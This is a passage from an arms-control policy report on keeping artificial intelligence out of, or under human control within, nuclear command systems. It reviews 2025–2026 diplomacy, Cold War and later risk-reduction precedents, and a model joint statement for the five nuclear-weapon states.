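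In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given also on behalf of Britain and the United States, the three governments complain that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications, and in the next sentence they repeat their 2022 commitment. The resolution's preamble mentions benefits only for nuclear disarmament, such as better verification. It does not mention that AI might filter false alarms or speed up the analysis of conflicting signals. The three governments therefore seem to object mainly to the resolution's view of AI. Their own promise of human control over decisions and their execution already matches most of the first demand.

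The United States also had a broader objection. It voted for a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". France and Britain did not join the United States in opposing the 2025 resolution. A joint statement by the five would avoid much of this objection because their governments would write it themselves, outside the UN.

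According to RSIS, Russia said it opposed the nuclear resolution because the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Taken at face value, this supports a statement by the five. But the Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put human control into practice, so Russia may also have been using the argument to postpone the matter. RSIS describes China's reasons for abstaining as similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan thought the text ignored risks outside NC3, and differences in how states run these systems and how much they disclose about them.

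RSIS infers from the votes that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations, and that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent this. That is plausible, since critics could judge a government against any detailed policy it published. Some supporters of the resolution worried instead that demanding human control might seem to approve of nuclear use as long as a human ordered it. Zimbabwe (2025) said it had voted for the resolution "not as a license for any use or threat of use".

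The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, in 2026. That November, Russia won a committee vote on a different AI resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the plenary was due to consider it in December. This resolution concerns AI governance in general, and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that it leaves out military use. It therefore does not continue resolution 80/23.

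### Talks among the five, and between Washington and Beijing

There is little public evidence of progress among the five as a group. On 29 April 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, told the NPT review conference that the United States had given detailed proposals "to Russia and China, and among the P5". The proposals covered initial steps on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, and his description of them did not mention AI. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that anyone had delivered a written proposal.

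The United States and China have had more success talking about AI than about nuclear weapons. Arms control consultations in November 2023 reportedly achieved little, and in July 2024 China stopped talks on nuclear risk reduction because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Biden and Xi still agreed on their sentence about human control four months later. This fits Perry World House's suggestion that issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than nuclear issues alone, though one sentence is weak evidence.

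In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to the White House, American officials proposed a dialogue with China through which the two governments could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. They made the proposal at a meeting between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. After Trump and Xi met, each government issued its own summary. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. China mentioned continued dialogue and stated that "AI must be kept under human control".

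War on the Rocks says the Chinese wording echoes the 2024 sentence. The new sentence covers all AI, not only its role in nuclear decisions, but it is less precise because it doesn't identify any decision that a human must make. The article classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They include no way to verify or enforce anything, and they don't limit what either country builds.

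### The Shenzhen meetings

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Pacific-rim economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the American channel CNBC that the two had agreed on the military use of AI, and called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of what they agreed:

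- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These versions differ in scope. The first applies to every military decision in which AI takes part, however small, while the other two cover only major actions. All three give the human a weak role, because a person can be "involved" by watching the system or by starting it. The first version even describes the AI as making the decision. The 2024 phrase, "human control over the decision", sets a stronger standard for the most important case.

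The agreement also covers conventional forces. A rule for conventional operations could help prevent inadvertent escalation, which a pledge limited to nuclear command would mostly fail to address. For example, it might require a person to approve a missile strike near another country's nuclear headquarters, although an AI could still have chosen the target. How much the agreement adds depends on its exact wording, and Bessent was paraphrasing it in a television interview. Trump said only that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

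On the same day Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a joint declaration. It has four points, none of which mentions AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). The first three concern reform of the UN, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials before international courts. In the fourth, the leaders repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but gave no date for it. Chinese state media and the Kremlin published the declaration, but the White House had not released any document when Daily Sabah reported on it.

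If Trump and Xi had agreed on AI that day, the declaration would have been an obvious way to include Russia. Russia's dislike of undefined terms such as "meaningful human control" may be one reason they did not, but the declaration avoids detail on every subject. Putin acknowledged afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it. The talks it promises on nuclear risks could still give the three governments a place to discuss AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said their officials would stay in contact at working level.

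Britain and France did not take part. *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), suggests that they could help bring China into further agreements. It proposes next steps such as advance notice of missile launches and crisis communication centres, but none on AI. It also explains why talks among all five states might suit most of their governments. Russian officials have wanted Britain and France in any multilateral arms control talks. The two have been reluctant to join such talks outside the existing process among the five, mainly because their arsenals are small. China has rejected three-way negotiations on reducing arsenals, but it has proposed that all five promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

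A statement on AI has an advantage in this format because it would not affect the size of anyone's arsenal, and arsenal size is the main reason China gives for refusing arms reduction talks. The five would still have to agree on the statement's scope. So far, the most that all five have accepted in some form is that humans should have the decisive role in nuclear use. China and Russia have not accepted the three Western states' language on information, and the Western states voted against a UN text that they thought undervalued AI.

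### The call by the ban-treaty states

The states that reject nuclear weapons have also asked for human control. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference in New York, which all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, the parties warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear "command, control, communication and early warning systems" could make nuclear weapons more dangerous. By naming early warning, they removed an ambiguity in the previous year's UN resolution.

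The 75 governments, the strongest opponents of nuclear weapons, then called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They have no nuclear forces to protect and would lose nothing by demanding a complete ban on AI in nuclear command. They may have thought human control would be easier to obtain, or they may have wanted to avoid implying that nuclear weapons without AI are acceptable. Either way, a promise by the five nuclear-weapon states to separate AI from nuclear command and control would go further on AI than what these governments reportedly demanded.

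## Earlier declarations and agreements on accidental nuclear war

Nuclear-armed governments have been making promises about accidental war since the 1960s, and the record of those promises is the best available guide to what a joint statement on AI might achieve. The promises vary widely. Reagan and Gorbachev stated a principle, Clinton and Yeltsin changed the settings of their missiles, and India and Pakistan agreed not to attack certain sites. The least known are routine arrangements for passing messages, some in use for decades.

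### Statements of principle

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at their first meeting, in Geneva in November 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That sentence doesn't commit either government to any action, but in the same joint statement (Reagan Library, 1985) the leaders agreed to speed up talks on nuclear arms, supported the principle of halving those arms, and asked experts to study the idea of centres for reducing nuclear risk. The two governments agreed to set up the centres less than two years later, and in December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

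The leaders of the P5 repeated the sentence on 3 January 2022. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the 1985 Geneva statement was full of concrete commitments, while the 2022 statement had none. SIPRI also mentions that the superpowers had just opened nuclear negotiations in 1985. The Geneva statement may therefore have been more a sign of improving relations than a cause of the treaties that followed.

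Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had already reaffirmed the sentence in June 2021, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Moniz and Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, welcomed the January text as the first in which all five affirmed the sentence together. The PIR Center's *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022) explains that Russia initiated the text and that the five had planned to present it at an NPT review conference, which was then postponed.

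In the full text, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022), each of the five also said it intended to maintain and strengthen its "national measures to prevent unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons". A government could describe removing AI from its warning centres as one of these measures, so all five have already accepted the general aim behind the proposal. But they set no deadline, named no measures and provided no way to check compliance.

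The Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Security Council Members Pledge to Avoid Nuclear War* noted that roughly 100,000 Russian troops had gathered at Ukraine's border when the statement appeared. Russia invaded seven weeks later. Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history, and three days into the war he ordered his nuclear forces onto special alert. American officials said they saw no matching change in those forces.

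The invasion did not break the letter of the statement. The five had called avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states one of their foremost responsibilities, and Ukraine is not a nuclear-weapon state. But they had also affirmed that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war", and Russia's use of nuclear threats to keep other countries from helping Ukraine is much harder to reconcile with that. Russia has not used nuclear weapons in the war, but nobody can tell whether the statement is part of the reason.

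The five did stay in contact. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *P5 Conferences* (2026) includes a Russian press release about a working-level meeting in Riyadh on 29 February 2024, which Russia chaired two years into the war. The five had been holding such meetings since 2009, so this one probably happened more out of habit than because of the statement. The sentence has also been repeated, most recently in the Shenzhen declaration, but it is easy to repeat because it requires no action.

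### Promises about where missiles point

In the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May of that year they would no longer aim their strategic missiles at anyone. This detargeting pledge is the closest precedent for a promise about software, because a missile's target is only data in a computer.

The White House (1994) explained how this would work. The weapon system's computers store several targets for each missile, and American crews had routinely kept missiles on alert set to one from the war plans. Trident and Peacekeeper missiles would now hold no target. The older Minuteman III needed a constant reference to keep its guidance aligned, so crews would aim it at the ocean. The White House knew nothing about Russia's measures except that Russia had described them as "comparable".

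The Pentagon announced on 31 May 1994 that it had finished detargeting its missiles. Its spokeswoman, Kathleen DeLaski, called detargeting "an important symbolic point" but acknowledged that nobody could actively verify it and that the military could retarget the missiles "fairly quickly", according to *Defense Department Report, Tuesday, May 31* (1994). *Mutual Detargeting*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the retargeting time at "seconds to minutes".

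Bruce Blair, who had interviewed Russian scientists about Perimeter, told Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (Blair, 1997) that Russian crews had put their missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in memory. With one order over a computer network called Signal-A, the General Staff could re-aim every silo-based missile at the United States in ten seconds. That would have taken about 1% of the 15 minutes that Russia's procedures allowed for launching on warning. Blair (2007) later wrote that detargeting makes even less difference on American submarines, because the missile's computer loads its wartime targets during the launch sequence anyway.

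Detargeting could still have limited the damage from an accident. The table shows the effect in each case, on Blair's account.

| Kind of launch | American missile | Russian missile |
|---|---|---|
| Leader orders it | Flies to its wartime target after a negligible delay | Flies to its wartime target after about ten seconds |
| Accident | Lands in the ocean | Reverts to its main wartime target |
| Someone without authority | Could easily be re-aimed at a wartime target | Reverts to its main wartime target |

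If Blair was right, both governments made the same promise but only one made an accident less deadly. His evidence on Russia came from his own research, and he told Congress that no one knew for sure what Russia had done. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) reports that supporters of the agreement believed a missile launched by accident from either country would miss its strategic targets. They also valued the agreement as a sign of improved relations. But even a missile heading for the ocean could start a crisis, because the other side's satellites would detect the launch before anyone could work out where the missile would land.

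Outsiders can't check a promise to detarget missiles because the change isn't visible. Satellites can count silos, but they can't read the target settings in a missile's memory. If Russia had let an American inspector look at a launch officer's screen, it would have risked exposing secret guidance software, and the inspector would have learned only the setting at that moment, which Russia could have changed soon afterwards. *Strategic Detargeting*, published in The Moscow Times in 1994, noted that neither country had let outside observers confirm the new settings, but it still said the agreement made accidental nuclear war less likely.

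Clinton claimed more for the agreement than anyone could verify. In June 1997 Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman who supported missile defence, told the House that Clinton had said on 130 occasions that Russian missiles no longer pointed at America's children. According to Weldon's remarks in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), the Pentagon had reported to Congress the year before that the claim was impossible to verify. Weldon had partisan reasons to attack Clinton, but Ronald Dellums, the Democrat who spoke against his amendment, agreed that the claim could not be verified. Dellums objected only to making the president certify something unverifiable.

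Britain and Russia announced a similar promise in February 1994, and China and Russia made one later that year, along with a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In May 1997 Yeltsin surprised NATO leaders at a meeting in Paris by announcing that Russia would take the warheads off the missiles aimed at their countries. His aides quickly corrected him, saying Russia would only stop aiming the missiles at those countries. Removing the warheads would have been a far stronger measure, since putting them back takes much longer than ten seconds and a satellite might detect the work.

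In June 1998, Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that the United States and China would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Clinton said this "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, as Diamond reports in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. Ten days later, the Pentagon's spokesman told a reporter that American forces had not been aimed at any country since 1994, so the United States had nothing to change. The exchange, in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998), suggests that the two governments may not yet have settled the details. Most analysts at the time believed that China stored its warheads separately from its long-range missiles. If they were right, this practice did far more to prevent an accident than the promise did.

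China at first refused to detarget unless the United States also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but in 1998 it agreed even though Clinton had not made that promise. China still wants the five nuclear-weapon states to rule out first use, and may ask for this again in return for joining a statement on AI. The 1998 agreement suggests that it might drop the condition, at least for a promise that requires little of it.

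All five made the declaration together on 1 May 2000, in paragraph 10 of a statement to that year's NPT review conference. The *Letter dated 1 May 2000 from the representatives of France* and the other four states (de La Fortelle, Sha and colleagues, 2000) says that "none of our nuclear weapons are targeted at any State". This covers every nuclear weapon and every country, while the earlier agreements covered strategic missiles. It describes targeting at the time and contains no commitment about the future. The Acronym Institute, which reported from the conference, wrote that delegates welcomed the paragraph as a confidence-building measure even though some missiles can be retargeted within minutes. The five repeated the claim in January 2022, but in more than two decades none of them had shown the others any evidence for it.

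### How far the comparison with AI holds

A trained model is also data that people can copy onto a computer, and satellite images can't show whether a warning centre uses one. A joint statement on AI would therefore share the main weakness of detargeting. It would be even weaker in one respect, because a government always knows where its own missiles point but may not know that a supplier has put a trained model into a software update.

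Reversing a promise about AI could take much longer than ten seconds, though. Engineers would have to connect a new model to the sensors and test it, and officers would have to learn to use it. A government that had removed its models could not do this during a missile alarm. But one that had only switched them off could turn them back on almost immediately, just as Russia could call up targets it had left in memory. The five states would need to say whether they were promising to remove their models or only to switch them off.

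The comparison also gives the proposal some support. According to Blair, detargeting made an accidental American launch less deadly whether or not Russia kept its side of the agreement. Similarly, a state that took an unreliable model out of its warning system would lower its own risk of acting on a false alarm, even if its rivals cheated. It would gain much less from its rivals' promises, which it couldn't rely on in a crisis. An unverified statement could therefore be worth complying with, even if it gave no state a reason to relax its precautions.

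### Hotlines and notifications

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in June 1963, after some messages between their leaders took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Each government agreed to keep its end of the link working and to deliver incoming messages to its leader promptly. The link carried only text. Neither side needs inspectors to check the other's compliance, because the operators exchange test messages around the clock and would notice at once if replies stopped.

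The United States and the Soviet Union used the hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, as War on the Rocks recounts. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have concluded that the United States was entering the war. The hotline could not resolve every dispute, and late in the 1973 war the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces.

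In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement on nuclear accidents, with no end date. Each agreed to maintain its safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to improve them as it thought necessary. Each must also tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. The same duty applies if a country's warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. France and Britain made their own accident agreements with Moscow in 1976 and 1977, but China did not.

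The clause on interference is the most useful precedent for AI, although its drafters were thinking more of jamming than of hacking. A government that found an AI agent inside its warning network could cite the clause as a reason to contact Moscow or Washington. But each government judges for itself whether an incident is serious enough to report, and the other side may never learn of one that went unreported. Some incidents may also fall outside the terms. In the November 1979 alarm, the sensors had detected no missiles and nobody had interfered with them, so on a narrow reading the United States was not required to notify Moscow.

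There is little public evidence that either side has used the accident clauses. The best example is from October 1986, when a fire broke out off Bermuda on K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Gorbachev sent Reagan a message within about a day to assure him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which experts were to study under the 1985 Geneva statement, began work in 1988 under an agreement signed in September 1987. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Soviet one was in the Ministry of Defence. Officers at each centre send and receive notices in standard formats, day and night. Unlike the hotline, which is for leaders in a crisis, the centres handle routine messages, which keeps them staffed and tested in quiet times.

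They have also been useful in a few unusual situations. On 11 September 2001 the United States used them to reassure the Kremlin that the American defensive posture was not aimed at Russia, according to ECFR. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. War on the Rocks writes that Barack Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election, although press reports at the time said that the message went through the centres' cyber channel.

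Most of the centres' routine work has concerned arms control and missile launches. Under an agreement of May 1988, each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. The notice states the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land. The 1971 agreement had covered only launches that went beyond a country's own territory in the other's direction. Compliance is easy to check because each side's early-warning satellites would detect an unannounced launch by the other.

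This arrangement has outlasted most of the others between Washington and Moscow. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of launches. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It warned the United States through the centres about half an hour beforehand, although the 1988 agreement did not cover missiles of that range. The missile could have carried nuclear warheads, so a warning officer might have misread the launch.

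China and Russia also notify each other of launches under their own agreement. China has no such agreement with the United States, but according to ECFR, it told Washington in advance about missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. This suggests that China objects more to being obliged to give notice than to giving it.

Norway had notified Russia in advance about the research rocket launched in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the radar crews who detected it. The 1988 agreement did not cover that launch because the agreement applies only to Russian and American missiles.

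### A promise not to attack

India and Pakistan signed a different kind of agreement on 31 December 1988, before either had declared itself a nuclear power. Each promised not to attack the other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of significant amounts of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each government gives the other a list of its installations with their latitude and longitude.

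No inspectors check the lists, although each government can compare the other's list with its own intelligence. Each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. An attack would be obvious, and neither country has carried one out. The governments have exchanged lists every year since 1992, including during the Kargil war of 1999 and a military standoff in 2001 and 2002. They did so again in January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting of May 2025.

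It is unclear how much the promise has restrained either side. India and Pakistan share a long border, so each already has good reason not to bomb a reactor whose fallout might drift into its own territory. But the agreement sets a clear standard for judging each government's conduct. During the fighting in 2025, an Indian air marshal publicly denied rumours that India had struck a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills.

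The agreement also does not list command posts, so India's strike near Pakistan's nuclear command centres in 2025 did not violate it. It does not help with accidents either. In March 2022 India fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan by mistake and did not publicly admit it until two days later, even though the two countries had military hotlines.

The five states might make a similar promise not to attack one another's nuclear warning and command systems, including by cyberattack. This promise would lack two things that make the agreement work in South Asia. Listing reactors gives away little because they are large and visible, but an enemy could use a list of command posts to choose targets. Everyone would also know if a country bombed a reactor, whereas the victim of a cyber intrusion may not discover it for months or be able to prove who did it.

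### Features that went with lasting use

The promises that have stayed in steady use require someone to do something regularly, and the other side would notice if it stopped.

| Promise | Regular action required | Would the other side notice a lapse? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva statement, 1985 | None | No | Experts' study led to the risk reduction centres |
| P5 statement, 2022 | None | No | Leaders repeat the sentence |
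| Detargeting, 1994 to 2000 | None after the first change | No | Reaffirmed in 2022, never confirmed |
| Hotline, 1963 | Test messages | Yes | Crises in 1967 and 1973 |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Only after an incident | Often not | Few publicly known cases |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Daily traffic | Yes | Routine notices; September 2001 |
| Launch notifications, 1988 | Before every launch | Yes, by satellite | Continued after New START |
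| India–Pakistan agreement, 1988 | Yearly lists | Yes, if no list came | Every year since 1992 |

Countries can abandon a promise even after acting on it regularly. Russia and the United States exchanged thousands of notices about their forces under New START, but Russia still suspended the treaty. In 2023 Russia also stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Both arrangements revealed far more about a country's forces than a launch notice does, and New START also limited those forces. The arrangements that lasted may simply have been the ones that required the least of their members.

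These eight cases also provide less evidence than eight independent cases would. The hotline, the centres and the launch notifications all link the same two governments, and the notifications travel through the centres, so they are closer to one success than to three. An arrangement's lasting use also does not show that it prevented a war. Nobody can say what Soviet commanders would have done in June 1967 without Johnson's message, and there has been no accidental nuclear war between countries that lacked these arrangements either.

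China is the hardest case to judge from this record. It has had a direct presidential link with Washington since May 1998, the month before the detargeting promise, but ECFR finds that the two countries have almost no risk-reduction agreements. A pattern drawn mostly from agreements between Washington and Moscow may not apply to Washington and Beijing.

Like detargeting, a bare declaration that AI will stay out of nuclear command would require no regular action and provide no way to notice a lapse. The five states could add regular actions, such as exchanging a yearly list of the systems the declaration covers or notifying one another of AI incidents through existing channels. The closest precedent for such notifications is the cyber channel that the United States and Russia opened in 2013, whose best-known message is still Obama's warning of October 2016.

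## Wording, objections and verification of a joint statement

Most proposals for a joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons would have governments keep humans in control of nuclear use. Only a few would keep AI out of nuclear command, and these differ on which kinds of AI to exclude.

### Who has proposed a statement

An early proposal came from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. According to the Arms Control Association, it recommended in 2021 that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to talk to Russia and China separately about how AI affects stability in a crisis.

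In 2023 the State Department included a pledge on nuclear weapons in its first draft of a political declaration on military AI. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech to a gathering of Nobel laureates in Italy, notes that the current version omits it. The department may have dropped the pledge because few of the governments it hoped would sign have nuclear weapons. In 2024 Paul Dean asked China and Russia to match the Western promise of human control, which he called "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour" (Thubron, *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control*).

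In December 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems went much further, recommending that the British government lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Such a prohibition would mean full separation, but British policy still leaves room for AI in the country's strategic systems.

Experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states discussed the subject in Geneva in December 2024, at the last of a series of roundtables that began in 2022. Two accounts of their discussions, published within two days of each other, differ on how much of the nuclear system to separate from AI. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) lists among the experts' key observations that neural networks "should not be used in military systems, especially not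 in nuclear systems". Rule-based software could still support decisions, as long as leaders had other sources to compare it with. The account from the Future of Life Institute, which supported the roundtables, is less strict. It would let a state use "probabilistic AI" to detect threats if it had another source of input, and would put an air gap only around the launch command.

The Geneva organisers say that their summary is not a consensus document and that the experts disagreed. If experts who could speak for themselves did not settle whether to exclude neural networks, five governments would probably find it harder to agree.

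Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants all nuclear-armed states to promise human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wants a partial separation, in which AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority and AI would not choose nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war. In a September editorial, he also called for independent audits and cited an appeal from Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations.

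Three of the five governments have reportedly discussed a text themselves. Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA em armas* relays a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that China, Russia and the United States were negotiating over AI in nuclear command before the Shenzhen summit. The proposals included a commitment to human control over nuclear use. The declaration the three leaders issued eight days later did not mention AI.

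| Proposal | Who would commit | Main demand | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commission on AI, 2021 | Key states | Only humans authorise nuclear use | Human control |
| House of Lords committee, 2023 | As many states as possible | No AI in NC3 | Full separation |
| Paul Dean, 2024 | China and Russia, preferably with the other three | A promise like the Western one | Human control, including information and execution |
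| Geneva roundtable, 2024 | The five | Humans decide; no neural networks in nuclear systems | Separation from one kind of AI |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | The five | Human responsibility, including for decision support | Human control, with an air gap around the launch command |
| Kimball, 2026 | All nuclear-armed states | Human control; no AI targeting | Human control, with two partial separations |
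| Talks before Shenzhen, 2026 | China, Russia and the US | Humans control decisions on nuclear use | Human control |

### A model statement, clause by clause

The next table contains an illustrative draft that borrows from these proposals, with a weaker and a stronger version of each clause. No government has proposed this text.

| Subject | Model clause | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
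| Launch authority | A person must authorise each use of nuclear weapons at the time, and people must carry out the order | Humans remain responsible for nuclear use | No AI carries or checks a launch order, and no automatic system transfers launch authority |
| Warning | Anyone who confirms a warning of attack must have sensor data that no trained model has processed | Humans oversee warning systems | No trained model processes warning data |
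| Decision support | Staff must label any AI-generated material for a leader considering nuclear use, and check it against the original reports | AI only supports human decisions | No AI-generated material reaches a leader considering nuclear use |
| Attacks on others' systems | No state disrupts or alters another's nuclear warning and command systems by cyber means | No state uses AI with the intent to harm those systems | No state enters, disrupts or strikes those systems by any means |
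| Consultation | The five exchange a list of covered systems every year, and report within hours any AI incident that could look like an attack | The five continue to consult | The five also report to an international body and accept independent audits |

The words "at the time" matter in the launch clause because the commission's 2021 phrase does not specify when the human must authorise nuclear use. A president who switched on an automatic retaliation system on Monday could claim to have authorised a launch it made on Thursday. Requiring a person to authorise each use when it happens would rule that out. Britain could keep its prime minister's letters to submarine commanders, because a launch would still require a commander to act on the letter. If officers in a bunker make the last decision in Russia's Perimeter system, Russia could keep it too, and only the stronger version would restrict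 it.

Small changes in wording can also widen the clause by accident. In its 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly asked for policies under which nuclear command systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. A warning model whose alert automatically convened the president's emergency conference could be said to initiate a decision, even though it made no decision itself. Kimball's version forbids automated action that leads to nuclear "employment or escalation" without human approval. "Escalation" could include a conventional strike or a change in alert level, which would make the clause more useful against inadvertent escalation but harder to negotiate.

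The effect of the warning clause depends on how the five states define AI. A ban on neural networks, as in the Geneva summary, would still allow the rule-based equipment of the Cold War. But it would also allow other methods that learn from examples, such as decision trees, which can also fail on unfamiliar data. The experts' stated reason for the ban is that neural networks are unpredictable and "non-deterministic". They are unpredictable, since nobody can be sure how a trained classifier will treat data unlike its examples. But a classifier with fixed settings is normally deterministic, meaning that it gives the same answer for the same data. The Future of Life Institute's phrase, "probabilistic AI", could cover too much, since radars have used probability calculations to track objects for decades. "Trained model", meaning software whose settings come from examples, would be a better term.

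The model clause allows AI in warning systems but protects officers' ability to check the sensors directly, which is how they exposed the American false alarms. A government that rejects separation might accept this, because it would keep all the possible benefits of AI. The clause would be much weaker if officers had the raw data but no time or training to use it.

The weaker wording on decision support is close to one of the Future of Life Institute's principles, to use AI "only as a decision support tool". That would allow a language model to write the whole briefing. The institute adds that humans should keep control over how they assess the software's input, but this describes an attitude more than a procedure. An inspector general could, however, look for a label and a check against the original reports.

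Kimball's ban on AI targeting is more specific but treats two different activities alike. Staff who choose targets for a war plan have months to find a model's mistakes. In "adaptive targeting", software proposes new targets during a war, and staff might have only minutes to find mistakes. Banning AI in adaptive targeting would prevent more danger than banning it in war planning, and states would give up less. War plans still matter, because they determine most of the options a president sees.

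The United States would be unlikely to accept the stronger version. Kimball quotes the current commander of STRATCOM, who told Congress in March 2026 that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it interpret large streams of data. The commander did not say which tasks use them, but an official who considers AI integral would not welcome a promise to remove it.

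The clause on attacks has the most loopholes. The Future of Life Institute's draft would forbid AI applications "with the intent to cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access" to another party's nuclear capabilities. An AI agent that entered a warning network by mistake would not violate this clause, because nobody intended the intrusion. A separate line in the draft bans cyberattacks on NC3 and crisis communication channels, whether or not they use AI. This rule is better because a blinded warning centre is dangerous whether a person or an AI system blinded it.

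Governments would still have to decide whether to ban spying. An intruder who only reads data does no immediate damage, but the victim may not be able to tell spying from preparation for an attack, so the stronger version of the statement bans entry, even just to read data. Under that version, intelligence agencies would have to give up one of the best ways of checking whether a rival was keeping its other promises. Its ban on physical strikes would also restrict conventional war plans, because many satellites and radars serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

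Consultation seems the easiest clause to agree on, but the weaker version would add almost nothing because the five states already meet. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), citing anonymous diplomats, reports that officials of the five met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. None of the governments had publicly described the talks. France, which chairs the process, had listed its topics in April: strategic risks, fissile material, the nuclear test ban and strategic stability. AI might come under strategic risks, but the French foreign minister did not mention it.

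A useful clause would specify what the five states must report and how soon. The Future of Life Institute wants quick communication when an AI system in NC3 malfunctions "or in case of any doubt". The second condition is important because officers may need hours to confirm a malfunction, while a rival may already be reacting. But governments will be reluctant to admit weaknesses they do not yet understand. They might find it easier to report that an event was not an attack, without giving the cause.

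The institute suggests two ways to reach a statement. Officials could put AI on the agenda of their existing meetings and work upwards, or the leaders could issue a short statement on human control and then tell officials to negotiate the rest. The leaders' route would probably produce the launch clause alone. Its advantage is that it needs only one agreement at a summit, but three leaders had the opportunity in Shenzhen and did not take it.

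### Objections and replies

Many critics think a joint statement promising human control would require governments to give up nothing, because none of them wants to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to delegate that decision, and that the real dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed, all of which could lead humans to choose war.

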